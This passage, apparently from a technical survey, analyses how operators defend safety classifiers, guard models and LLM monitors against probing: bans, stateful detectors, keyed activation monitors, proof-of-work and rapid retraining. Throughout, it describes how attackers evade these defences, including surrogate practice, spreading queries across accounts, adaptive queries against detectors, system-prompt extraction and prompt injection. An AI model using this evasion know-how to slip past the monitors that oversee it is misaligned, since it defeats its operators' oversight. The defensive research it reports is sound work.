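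These results are about counterfactuals, which contain much more information than a reply of "under review". For a linear classifier, a single counterfactual reveals the entire boundary, because the direction from an input to the nearest point on the other side is the direction of the weights. The attacker in the experiment didn't use this shortcut. Gaikwad acknowledges that an experiment has yet to test abstention itself. The results are a good reason not to tell users the smallest change that would have got their input accepted, even though many honest users would find that explanation the most helpful.

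A separate test on two of the tasks simulated an attacker who knows the boundary and has 50 queries. The attacker always succeeded when the classifier never abstained, and also when it abstained on a random 30% of inputs. The attacker never succeeded when the classifier abstained near the boundary, but the set-up guaranteed this, because the attacker could use only inputs within a certain distance of the boundary and the classifier held all of those for review. That distance covered 90% of the available inputs, so an operator using this rule would have to review nine out of ten ordinary inputs.

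Mixing the rules doesn't produce a good compromise. If the operator uses the coin-flip rule for a random half of the queries and the near-boundary rule for the rest, an attacker who knows the boundary needs about three attempts on average to get a borderline input accepted. Copying the classifier still takes few queries unless the operator uses the coin-flip rule almost all the time (about 99% in the worst case for ε = 0.01), and at that rate the attacker who knows the boundary needs only 1.4 attempts on average.

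If anyone can download a classifier, its operator should assume that attackers know the boundary, so abstaining on inputs near it makes sense. The operator of a private classifier can get similar protection by blocking those inputs outright, as with the safety margins described earlier. The sender then sees an ordinary block instead of a signal that the boundary is near. However, honest users whose inputs fall in the margin lose the chance of a review.

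### Delayed and uninformative refusals

An attacker using active learning has to see each answer before choosing the next query, so delays can add up. If a forum took a day to decide on each post, the 920 queries for a 100-feature classifier would take two and a half years. The attacker could instead send 10,000 random posts at once and have the labels the next day.

When answers are delayed, an attacker can send queries in batches, using more messages to spend less time waiting. For the filter that blocks messages with too many capital letters, nine messages spread evenly over the possible range narrow the threshold to a tenth of that range, and nine more the next day narrow it to a hundredth. This takes 18 messages and two days, compared with seven messages when the answers are immediate. Delay doesn't protect an operator who returns scores in this way, because the equation-solving attack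 needs only one batch. Delay also suits a forum, which can hold a post overnight, much better than a chat assistant, which has to reply promptly.

If a refusal also identifies which of seven policies the input broke, each answer has eight possible outcomes and can carry up to three bits instead of one. An attacker copying the whole system could then need as little as a third of the queries. Using the same refusal for every category removes that information, as long as error messages and response times don't reveal it. But it also makes it harder for honest users to know what to change or to appeal a mistaken block.

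### Secret components

None of these measures affects an attacker who searches on their own copy of a guard model, a classifier that anyone can download. Every deployment of the same guard model has the same boundary, so an input that gets past the attacker's copy also gets past the one on the real service.

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that depends on a secret key. The provider uses the key to pick a random direction in the space of the LLM's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes, and then fine-tunes the LLM so that its activations point in this direction when a response breaks the rules and away from it otherwise. The monitor measures how closely a response's activations line up with the secret direction on average, and raises an alert if the result passes a threshold. An attacker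 who knows the whole method can build a similar monitor, but it will have a different key, and two random directions in a space with so many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

In one test, an automated attack practised on a substitute monitor before attacking the real one. Every monitor was set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless responses. Between 79% and 93% of the harmful responses escaped detection by the three monitors without a key. Against the keyed monitor, 37% did, ranging from 24% to 59% depending on the pair of keys. Practising against four keys at once didn't help. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates got past all four practice monitors, and six of those 16 got past a monitor with a fifth key that the attacker hadn't seen.

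The 37% figure overstates the keyed monitor's strength, because practising on the wrong key made the attacker worse off. When the same attack skipped the practice and ignored the monitor, 68% of its harmful responses escaped, so a sensible attacker would not practise. Without practice, between 75% and 90% escaped the three monitors that had no key, so the keyed monitor still had an advantage, but a smaller one. The fine-tuning also reduced the LLM's scores slightly, by up to 2.2 percentage points on a coding test.

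The monitor runs silently and blocks nothing, so the attacker gets no labels from it but receives every harmful response, including those that raise an alert. Its value depends on what the provider does after an alert, such as closing the account. If the provider used the monitor to block responses instead, attackers would see its decisions and could learn from them. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about how well the key would resist attack in that case.

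## Detecting and banning people who probe a classifier

The cost formula that Debenedetti and colleagues propose puts a price on each flagged query. If the operator bans an account after a fixed number of flags, that price is the cost of an account divided by the number of flags allowed. The attacker's bill is then

cost = queries × price per query + (flagged queries ÷ flags allowed before a ban) × price per account

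The price per account covers whatever it takes to open one, such as a phone number, a payment card or someone's time.

Suppose an attack takes 100,000 queries, the classifier flags half of them, and the operator bans an account at its fifth flag. The attacker uses up 10,000 accounts. The queries cost $50 at about $0.0005 each, which is what the UK AI Security Institute paid in its automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers. The accounts cost $5,000 at 50 cents each, the price in the forum example. Accounts make up 99% of the total, so doubling their price would deter this attacker far more than doubling the price of queries.

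### Choosing the ban threshold

A stricter threshold also bans more honest users, because every classifier flags some harmless queries. The table compares thresholds for the same attack and two kinds of honest user. Each honest user sends 1,000 queries a month. The classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of an ordinary user's queries, or one a month on average, and 1% of a specialist's, or ten a month. A specialist might be a microbiologist using an assistant with strict biology rules. The figures assume that wrong flags occur at random and expire after a month.

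| Flags before a ban | Accounts the attack uses up | Attacker's bill | Ordinary users banned per month | Specialists banned per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | $25,050 | 63% | almost all |
| 2 | 25,000 | $12,550 | 26% | almost all |
| 5 | 10,000 | $5,050 | 0.4% | 97% |
| 10 | 5,000 | $2,550 | almost none | 54% |
| 20 | 2,500 | $1,300 | almost none | 0.3% |

If the service has a million users and 1% of them are specialists, a five-flag threshold bans about 13,300 honest users a month, more than the number of accounts the attack uses up. Raising the threshold to 20 avoids nearly all of these bans, but it also cuts the number of accounts the attacker needs by three quarters.

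Reducing wrong flags is a better solution where possible. If the classifier made half as many, a five-flag threshold would ban 56% of specialists instead of 97%, and the attacker's costs would stay the same. In practice, wrong flags also cluster, because users often reword a harmless request and try again after the classifier blocks it, so the share of ordinary users banned would probably be higher than in the table.

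### Recognising near-duplicate queries

The formula counts only the queries that the classifier flags, and an attacker can often reduce these by sending more queries that it allows. An operator can respond by also flagging suspicious patterns across queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of past queries and looking for sequences that seem intended to produce an evasive input. Researchers call these defences stateful because their response to a query depends on earlier ones. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), a typical one stores past queries, measures how similar a new query is to them, and rejects the query or bans the account if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

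The defence that Chen and colleagues proposed checks each account separately, so an attacker can evade it by switching accounts. In *Blacklight* (2022), Li, Shan and colleagues demonstrated this with an attack that needed 322 answered queries. The detector caught the attacker about every 50 queries, but six bans did not stop the attack. At 50 cents an account, the seven accounts would have cost $3.50.

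The Blacklight defence compares each query with earlier queries from all accounts. To fingerprint an image, it rounds the pixel values, cuts the image into short overlapping segments, and computes a hash of each one. A hash is a short code that changes completely if any part of the input changes. Blacklight keeps 50 of each image's hashes and flags a new image if it shares more than 25 with any earlier one. Small changes to an image leave most of its segments the same after rounding, so the fingerprints still match. A million fingerprints take up about 2 GB.

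Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on four image classifiers with eight attacks. It detected every attack, usually within two to eight queries. For seven of the attacks, it flagged more than 96% of the queries. The eighth, an older and slower method, took 18 to 42 queries to detect, and on three of the classifiers Blacklight flagged only 64% of that attack's queries. Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, and none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. Without the defence, many succeeded nearly every time.

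Blacklight rejects queries instead of banning accounts, partly so that an honest user who is wrongly flagged loses one answer instead of an account. Mistakes would still be common on a large service. Blacklight wrongly flagged 0.37% of a million varied photos and 1.74% of still frames from videos. Li and colleagues cite a figure of 300 million images a day for Facebook's moderation systems, and at the 0.37% rate Blacklight would wrongly reject 1.1 million of them every day.

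Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight on a mixture of attack queries, unrelated photos and stills from surveillance cameras. On the larger of two image datasets, 42% of the queries it flagged were legitimate, mostly camera stills. Adjusting its settings removed these false alarms but cut its detection rate from 91% to 54%. Their method also checks whether the classifier's scores for similar images change in a consistent direction, as they tend to during an attack. This cut the share of legitimate queries among those flagged to 6% without reducing detection.

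Blacklight also worked on text in a small test with a film-review classifier. It detected all three attacks, flagged over 99% of their queries, and wrongly flagged 0.49% of legitimate reviews. False flags would probably be more common on a forum or chat assistant, because people reword messages, resend them and ask several versions of the same question.

### Spotting unnatural distributions

Extraction attacks don't always send near-duplicates. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) measures the distance from each new query to the client's nearest earlier query that received the same label. For ordinary inputs, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Many extraction attacks add artificial inputs, made by altering earlier ones by a set amount, and these produce spikes at particular distances. Once a client has sent 100 queries, PRADA scores how well the distances fit a bell curve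 and raises an alarm if the score is too low.

On a classifier of handwritten digits, with the alarm threshold set at 0.95, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 and 140 queries and raised no false alarms. It detected a third only after 5,560 queries, more than half of the 10,000 that the attack used. On a classifier of traffic signs, the strictest setting that gave no false alarms missed one of four attacks. A stricter setting caught all four, with false alarms on 0.1% of honest sequences. That figure excludes the many false alarms set off by a simulated car that photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached.

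Juuti and colleagues estimate that an attacker who knows how PRADA works would have to send between three and ten extra queries for each useful one to avoid detection. At ten extra queries, the attack with 10,000 queries would grow to about 110,000, and its cost would rise from $5 to $55 at $0.0005 per query. PRADA therefore adds little protection when queries are cheap, unless the operator also limits how many each account can send.

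*D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to extraction attacks that send only natural images, such as photos from an unrelated collection. PRADA also examines each client separately, so attackers can avoid it by spreading queries across accounts. In the worked example at the start of this section, each account lasts only about ten queries before its fifth flag, so PRADA would never collect the 100 queries it needs. Per-account detection is most useful against attackers whose queries the classifier seldom flags, because their accounts last long enough to build a history.

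### Attackers who adapt to the detector

A detector that rejects queries gives the attacker a second set of labelled examples, showing which queries it flags. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) found that attackers who adapted to this feedback raised their success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% against four stateful defences, including Blacklight. Blacklight's developers had calculated that an attacker who waited for the system to clear its store of past queries each day would need about three years to succeed.

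Defenders have since tried to base detection on more than one comparison between queries. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Query Provenance Analysis* that an attacker can make each query just different enough from earlier ones to avoid detection, but can't easily hide the pattern of the whole sequence. Their system links each new query to the most similar earlier ones. An attacker tries many variations on one input, moves to a better one and repeats the process, so the links form a tree, which honest queries don't. A statistical check excludes most honest traffic, and a neural network then examines the structure of what remains.

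In tests, adaptive attackers succeeded 4.08% of the time against this system and 77.63% of the time against Blacklight. The system wrongly flagged 0.04% of honest queries. Both adaptive strategies were older than the defence, so an attacker who designs a method for it may do better. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 25 different starting images has a 65% chance of getting at least one through.

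In malware detection, *MalProtect* (2023) reports a comparable improvement from using other signals as well as similarity. Attackers evaded earlier stateful defences more than 60% of the time in most cases, but evaded MalProtect at most about 18% of the time.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji et al., 2026) applies sequence analysis to conversations with LLMs. Its system, AdvGuard, protects the system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives the model. A user might ask about the model's guidelines, then about one rule, then for its exact wording, and each request could look harmless on its own.

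AdvGuard first scores each request individually and blocks obvious attempts. It then links each remaining request to the most similar earlier request in the session, if the two are similar enough. When a group of linked requests becomes unusually large or tightly connected, a neural network checks whether its structure resembles an attack. These steps take about 33 milliseconds per request.

In tests that mixed attacks with honest requests, AdvGuard detected 91% to 100% of the attack queries. It also detected nearly all attacks of types absent from its training. When automated attackers could revise their requests in response to its blocks, they recovered the exact system prompt at most 1% of the time.

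AdvGuard's false positive rate in these tests was as high as 3.4%. If that rate applied to whole conversations and one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, AdvGuard would flag about 34 honest conversations for every attack. That rate is tolerable if a flag only blocks a request, but far too high for automatic bans.

Nayan and colleagues don't claim that AdvGuard enforces content rules, so its results don't show how well the approach would detect someone probing a safeguard classifier. The paper also excludes attackers who work together across accounts or sessions.

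### Accounts as the scarce resource

Bans and per-account detection both depend on new accounts being hard to get. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three well-funded Chinese AI developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. They were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models (distillation), not looking for ways past a safeguard classifier, but an attacker who was could get accounts from the same kind of supplier.

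The developers bought access through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once, twice as many as the worked example requires, and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Moonshot made 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts, or several thousand per account. An account can last that long because a single request for coding help or data analysis looks ordinary.

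Evidence linking accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised traffic and many variations of one prompt, exposed the networks. When an operator can link accounts, it can count flags across the group and ban all the accounts together. The formula should then use the price of an account that the operator can't link to the others. If the 10,000 accounts in the example fell into groups of 20 and the operator banned each group at its fifth flag, the attacker would need 200,000 accounts. However, a wrong link can get many honest people banned at once, such as everyone using the same university network.

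Bans are also less likely to affect attackers who use resellers. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that attackers were using "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An attacker who buys from a reseller pays its price per query and may never open an account. The reseller spreads the cost of a banned account across its customers, and the attacker's flagged queries are mixed with other people's traffic.

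### Raising the price of an account

An identity check can raise the price of an account. If a verified account cost $20 instead of 50 cents, the 10,000 accounts in the example would cost $200,000. Identity checks also make bans harder to escape, because a person can't get new identities as easily as new email addresses. But they burden honest users who lack documents, want to stay anonymous, or don't trust the operator to keep their records safe. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which resellers had exploited most, so students, researchers and small companies now face more checks.

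Verification can also reduce wrongful bans. If the operator knew which users were specialists, it could allow them 20 flags and everyone else five. In the example with a million users, this would cut wrongful bans from about 13,300 a month to about 3,700. Attackers would then have a reason to steal or buy specialist accounts, which would last four times as long before being banned.

Payment checks are less intrusive. Requiring a payment card raises the price of an account and helps the operator link accounts that share a card. But it also excludes people without cards and ends anonymous free access. Families and companies often share a card, so a shared card isn't proof of fraud.

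Rate limits matter most when an attack produces few flags. If each account can send r queries a day and the attack has to finish within T days, the number of accounts the attacker needs is the larger of

flagged queries ÷ flags allowed and total queries ÷ (r × T).

An attacker limited to 50 queries a day per account needs at least 67 accounts to make 100,000 queries in a month. The limit makes no difference to an attacker who is already losing 10,000 accounts to bans, but it matters to one who has learned to avoid flags and could otherwise use a single account. It would also sometimes stop the ordinary users in the earlier table, who average 33 queries a day.

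### Making each query cost work

An operator can also use a proof-of-work scheme, which makes the user's computer spend time solving a puzzle before it can read the answer to a query. Typically, the server sends a piece of text, and the computer searches for an ending that gives the combined text a hash starting with a set number of zero bits. Each additional zero doubles the average work, so 10 zeros take about 1,000 attempts and 20 take about a million. The server can check the solution with a single hash.

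Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, give harder proof-of-work puzzles to users whose queries reveal more than usual about the classifier. They estimate how much each query reveals by training 50 or 250 models on the operator's data and measuring how much the models disagree on that query. More disagreement means the answer reveals more. The system adds up these estimates for each user and compares the total with that of a typical honest user who has sent as many queries. The puzzles take longer as the gap grows.

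The tests included a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories. The table shows how long it took to get all the answers and how accurate the resulting copy was.

| Who is asking | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user with realistic photos | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 66% |
| Attacker with realistic photos, half of them unlabelled | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 92% |
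| Attacker with unrelated photos | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 6.6 hours | 64% |
| Attacker with unrelated photos, more queries | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 88% |
| Attacker with artificial images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87% |

The puzzles slowed attackers who had no realistic data by a factor of 9 to about 170. They barely affected the attacker who had realistic photos and made the best copy, because that attacker's queries looked like an honest user's. Many people who attack safeguard classifiers also have realistic data.

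The slowdowns also cost attackers very little money. At an assumed five cents per processor-hour, 24 hours of puzzles costs $1.20. Harder puzzles would cost attackers more but would also make honest users wait longer. The researchers set the difficulty so that an honest user's total time would at most double, which they call "not prohibitive but also non-negligible". People with slow computers wait longest, and the puzzles use electricity without producing anything of value. Having a secure processor prove that it has waited for a set time would use less energy but require special hardware.

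The system keeps a running total for each user, so an attacker could reset it by opening a new account. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty separately for each query instead, but they didn't test this.

### Attacks that bans can't reach

An operator can't ban an attacker for queries sent to a surrogate model, because the operator never sees them. The Blacklight paper excludes attacks that query only a surrogate from what its system is meant to stop, and suggests combining the system with training that makes the classifier harder to fool. Blacklight still helps if the surrogate is so inaccurate that the attacker must also query the real classifier. In tests of two attacks that started with a surrogate and then refined the input on the real classifier, the attackers needed about 1,200 to 1,500 further queries, and Blacklight detected every attack after two of them.

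If the attacker searches on a downloaded copy of the classifier, or uses a change that takes no queries to find, the number of flagged queries in the formula is close to zero at any ban threshold.

Bans also do little against people who copy a working method, because each of them needs only one account, even if the original attacker paid for 10,000 to find it.

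## Retraining so that an attacker's labels go out of date

Retraining the classifier can block a method for everyone who copied it, whereas a ban removes only one account. Retraining also makes the attacker's labelled examples less useful, because each label records what one version of the classifier decided, and the next version will decide some cases differently. An attacker who wants up-to-date labels has to send queries and lose accounts again.

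How much retraining helps depends on the resources the attacker and defender each need per round, and on how many methods that got past the previous version still work on the new one.

### The race

The spammer in the forum example needed 210 accounts, $105 and 11 days to get an advertisement past the filter. Suppose the method then earns $40 a day until the operator retrains the filter to block it, after which the spammer has to start again from nothing.

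| Days until the operator closes the method | Earnings | Profit after paying for the search | Share of the time with a working method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | −$65 | 8% |
| 3 | $120 | $15 | 21% |
| 7 | $280 | $175 | 39% |
| 14 | $560 | $455 | 56% |

The spammer breaks even if the method lasts a little under three days, so an operator who responds within a day makes the attack unprofitable. This is true even if each retraining costs the operator $350, more than three times what the search costs the spammer. Relative costs matter more when the attacker isn't trying to make money, because an attacker with a large enough budget can keep forcing the operator to retrain. They also depend on the number of attackers. Four spammers who search separately spend $420 in total for every $350 retraining, but if they share their methods, only one of them has to pay for a search.

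These figures hold only if every retraining blocks the old method. If the method has a 50% chance of surviving each retraining, it lasts two rounds on average, and the spammer facing a one-day response earns $80, which is still less than the attack costs. At 80%, the method lasts five rounds on average and the spammer earns $200, which makes the attack profitable again.

The operator can also retrain on a schedule, without waiting to discover a bypass. Weekly retraining would cost about $18,000 a year. A search that takes 11 days would then span two or three versions of the filter, and its early labels would come from a version no longer in use.

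### How few examples the defender needs

An attacker may need thousands of queries to find a method, but a defender can learn to block it from very few examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this with six known types of jailbreak and a guard model that screened requests to three LLMs. The defender saw one successful example of each type, and a language model wrote 1,000 imitations of each, applying the same method to different harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the guard on these imitations and on harmless queries.

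Attacks of the same types then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and variants that the defender had not seen succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Most of the benefit came from the imitations. When the researchers trained the guard on the original examples alone, repeated to fill the training set, 12% of attacks succeeded on average, compared with 1.3% when they used all the imitations.

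Peng and colleagues prepared the variants in advance, so no attacker studied the updated guard to look for a way round it. They warn that attackers who know how the response works might do so. They also assume that the developer can recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards. They say that rapid response may not be enough where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that looks for inputs unlike its training data and updates itself on them. The guard blocked all attacks of a new type after a median of two updates.

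Developers have also adopted this approach. Anthropic listed rapid response among its safeguards in a May 2025 report on protections against weapons-related misuse. When it introduced those protections, Anthropic said it expected people to find new jailbreaks and would need to improve its systems quickly. In December 2025, OpenAI released a retrained model for the agent in its Atlas browser after its own automated testing found a new class of prompt injection, in which text on a web page gives the agent instructions its user didn't intend. A developer that searches for bypasses itself can retrain before attackers use them. OpenAI still wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

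The most detailed account of retraining in production comes from the Chinese security company Sangfor. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company updates a small guard model. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then generate around 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, and the system keeps 50–70% of them, favouring those the current guard gets wrong. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand. Training uses eight processors for about six hours. At $3 per processor-hour and $100 per hour of staff time, an update costs roughly $350, the figure used in the race above. This excludes the fees for generating examples.

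Between April and June 2026 the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the generating models handled badly. Each update trains a new model on the data kept from every earlier round, so that closing one threat doesn't reopen another. After six rounds, the guard still had an F1 score of at least 96 out of 100 on all six threats that Ming and colleagues studied in detail. F1 falls when a classifier misses harmful inputs or blocks harmless ones. These tests measured how well each version handled the threats it had been trained on, but not how quickly attackers found a way past it.

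### When the attacker adapts too

In *NetGuise*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) tested what happens when both the defender and the evader retrain. The defender's classifiers identify the application behind an encrypted internet connection from the size, timing and direction of its first 30 packets, as a censor might do to block some applications. The evader's program pads and delays packets to make a blocked application look like a permitted one.

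The measure is targeted evasion, the share of altered connections that the classifier mistakes for the permitted application the evader chose. In each round, the censor trained a new classifier on its original data and the evader's latest altered traffic, and the evader then trained a new program in response. The table also gives results for the strongest earlier evasion method the researchers tested.

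| Times the censor has retrained | NetGuise, targeted evasion | Fall since the previous round | Strongest earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | | 61.5% |
| 1 | 62.8% | 19.6 points | 32.8% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 10.4 points | 23.5% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 5.6 points | 19.4% |
| 4 | 43.5% | 3.3 points | 17.8% |

Each retraining reduced evasion a little over half as much as the one before. If that pattern continued, evasion would level off just under 40%, though four rounds are weak evidence for a forecast. Retraining worked much better against a simpler method that made the same changes regardless of the traffic, cutting its evasion rate from 18.4% to 4.5%. The benefit of retraining therefore depends on how many different ways the attacker can still find to evade the classifier.

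Two features of the experiment favoured the evader. Its program saw all 30 packets before changing any of them. When it had to alter each packet as it was sent, targeted evasion on the same data averaged only 33.2%, even before any retraining. The censor also kept only the most recent round of altered traffic, whereas Sangfor keeps data from every round, so a censor with a longer memory might have recovered more. The study measured how much evasion remains after the attacker gets fresh labels, but not what it would take to get those labels, which could still deter some attackers.

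Having the classifier read more packets reduced evasion as much as four rounds of retraining. When the censor read 50 packets instead of 30, targeted evasion fell from 82.4% to 43.6%, and with 100 packets it fell to 26.1%. Accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed high, although the censor had to wait longer to decide. The evader still altered only the first 30 packets, so an evader who adapted would probably do better.

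### Bypasses and labels that carry over

Successive versions of a classifier usually share most of their training data, so they agree on most inputs and may share some mistakes. Whether a bypass survives retraining depends partly on how it works. Some attacks exploit accidental details of one version's boundary, and even a small change to that boundary can break them. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested ten inputs that an automated search had altered to get past a classifier on four snapshots from different points in one model's training. In the 28 cases where the snapshot had classified the original request as harmful, the altered version got past it twice.

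Other attacks rewrite the content in a form the classifier fails to recognise. About half of Jian and colleagues' rewritten posts, for example, also got past a moderator built on a different model. Routine retraining is likely to break many attacks of the kind Leong tested, but a rewriting method may keep working until the operator adds examples of it to the training data.

Old labels also remain partly useful. If retraining changed a random 10% of decisions, each old label could still be about half as useful as a new one, as with the deliberately wrong answers described earlier. But the changes are more likely to cluster around the methods the operator has just blocked, so labels for other kinds of input stay mostly correct. An attacker with a good surrogate can then update it with a few new labels, much as 500 images were enough for a solver to learn each new CAPTCHA scheme.

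### Why false positives can rise

Each time the defender blocks the most obvious attacks, those that remain look more like legitimate inputs. On the forum, advertisements that survive several rounds might read like members recommending products to each other. Suppose members write 200 genuine recommendations a day. A filter strict enough to catch a handful of these advertisements might also block 100 of those recommendations. Wu and colleagues expect the same problem for a censor that tightens its boundary around altered traffic, but they didn't measure it.

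Retraining doesn't always have this effect. Sangfor's original guard blocked 67% of harmless requests written in a style that attackers had begun to use, because it treated the style itself as a sign of harm. Retraining with harmless examples in the same style cut this to 1.7%. The result also depends on how the training examples are chosen. When the researchers trained a guard for a different threat only on examples that the old version had classified wrongly or with low confidence, it wrongly blocked 8.8% of harmless inputs, compared with 1.5% under their usual method.

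In the Rapid Response tests, refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly, partly because the researchers reset the guard's threshold to keep its refusal rate the same. Neither study tested attackers who respond to each update by making their inputs more like honest ones, which is when false positives are most likely to rise.

### Knowing when to retrain

The operator can respond within a day only if they notice the bypass. They can look for one with drift monitoring, which checks whether the classifier's scores have changed overall. Leong's monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set. If 95% of posts normally score below 0.1 but only 70% of the latest ones do, the gap is 25 percentage points. The monitor finds the largest such gap at any score and raises an alarm if it exceeds a limit set using normal traffic.

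In 86.8% of 800 test runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the stream changed and raised none on a matching stream that didn't change. With a window of 100 scores, it detected the change after about 40 inputs on average. These tests were easy because the stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation that mixed harmful inputs into normal traffic, the monitor detected them at least 80% of the time only once they made up about 20% of the stream. If a spammer sends 100 of a forum's 10,000 daily posts, those posts make up 1% of the traffic. When Leong tested the monitor on a mixture of harmless traffic, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, and recalibrating on similar traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

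More basically, drift monitoring can miss successful attacks because inputs that get past the classifier receive low scores, as harmless inputs do. In tests with inputs that had got past the classifier, the monitor missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs. It is more likely to detect the blocked attempts an attacker makes while searching for a bypass than the bypass itself.

Comparing the classifier with a second model can reveal some bypasses, because an input tailored to one model often fails to fool another. Leong collected 49 altered inputs that the main classifier scored as safe. One other classifier gave clearly different scores on 37 of them, the best single classifier did so on 46, and two classifiers together caught 48. A small general-purpose LLM caught 41 and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts. At that rate, a forum with 10,000 posts a day would have about 70 false alarms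 a day.

The comparison detects nothing when both models agree. In a test with 50 harmful prompts that two LLMs generally recognised as harmful, it raised only one alarm. That does little damage, since the main model would block those prompts anyway. The danger is a harmful input that both models allow. An attacker with access to both models' weights could aim for this, and in Leong's test such an attacker got past both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally recognised as harmful. Rewritten posts that fool several moderators cause the same problem, since the methods most likely to survive retraining are also the ones a second model is most likely to miss.

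Operators therefore still depend on people to find some bypasses. *AdaptiveGuard* learns only from inputs that look unusual, and when Ming and colleagues tested it on their six threats, it never reacted to two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language. Sangfor learns mainly from customers which harmful topics its guard doesn't cover. It also groups live conversations that are far in meaning from the training data, and sends any group of 30 or more to its staff. Staff must confirm every threat before retraining begins, because an attacker might otherwise trigger retraining to feed the guard misleading examples.
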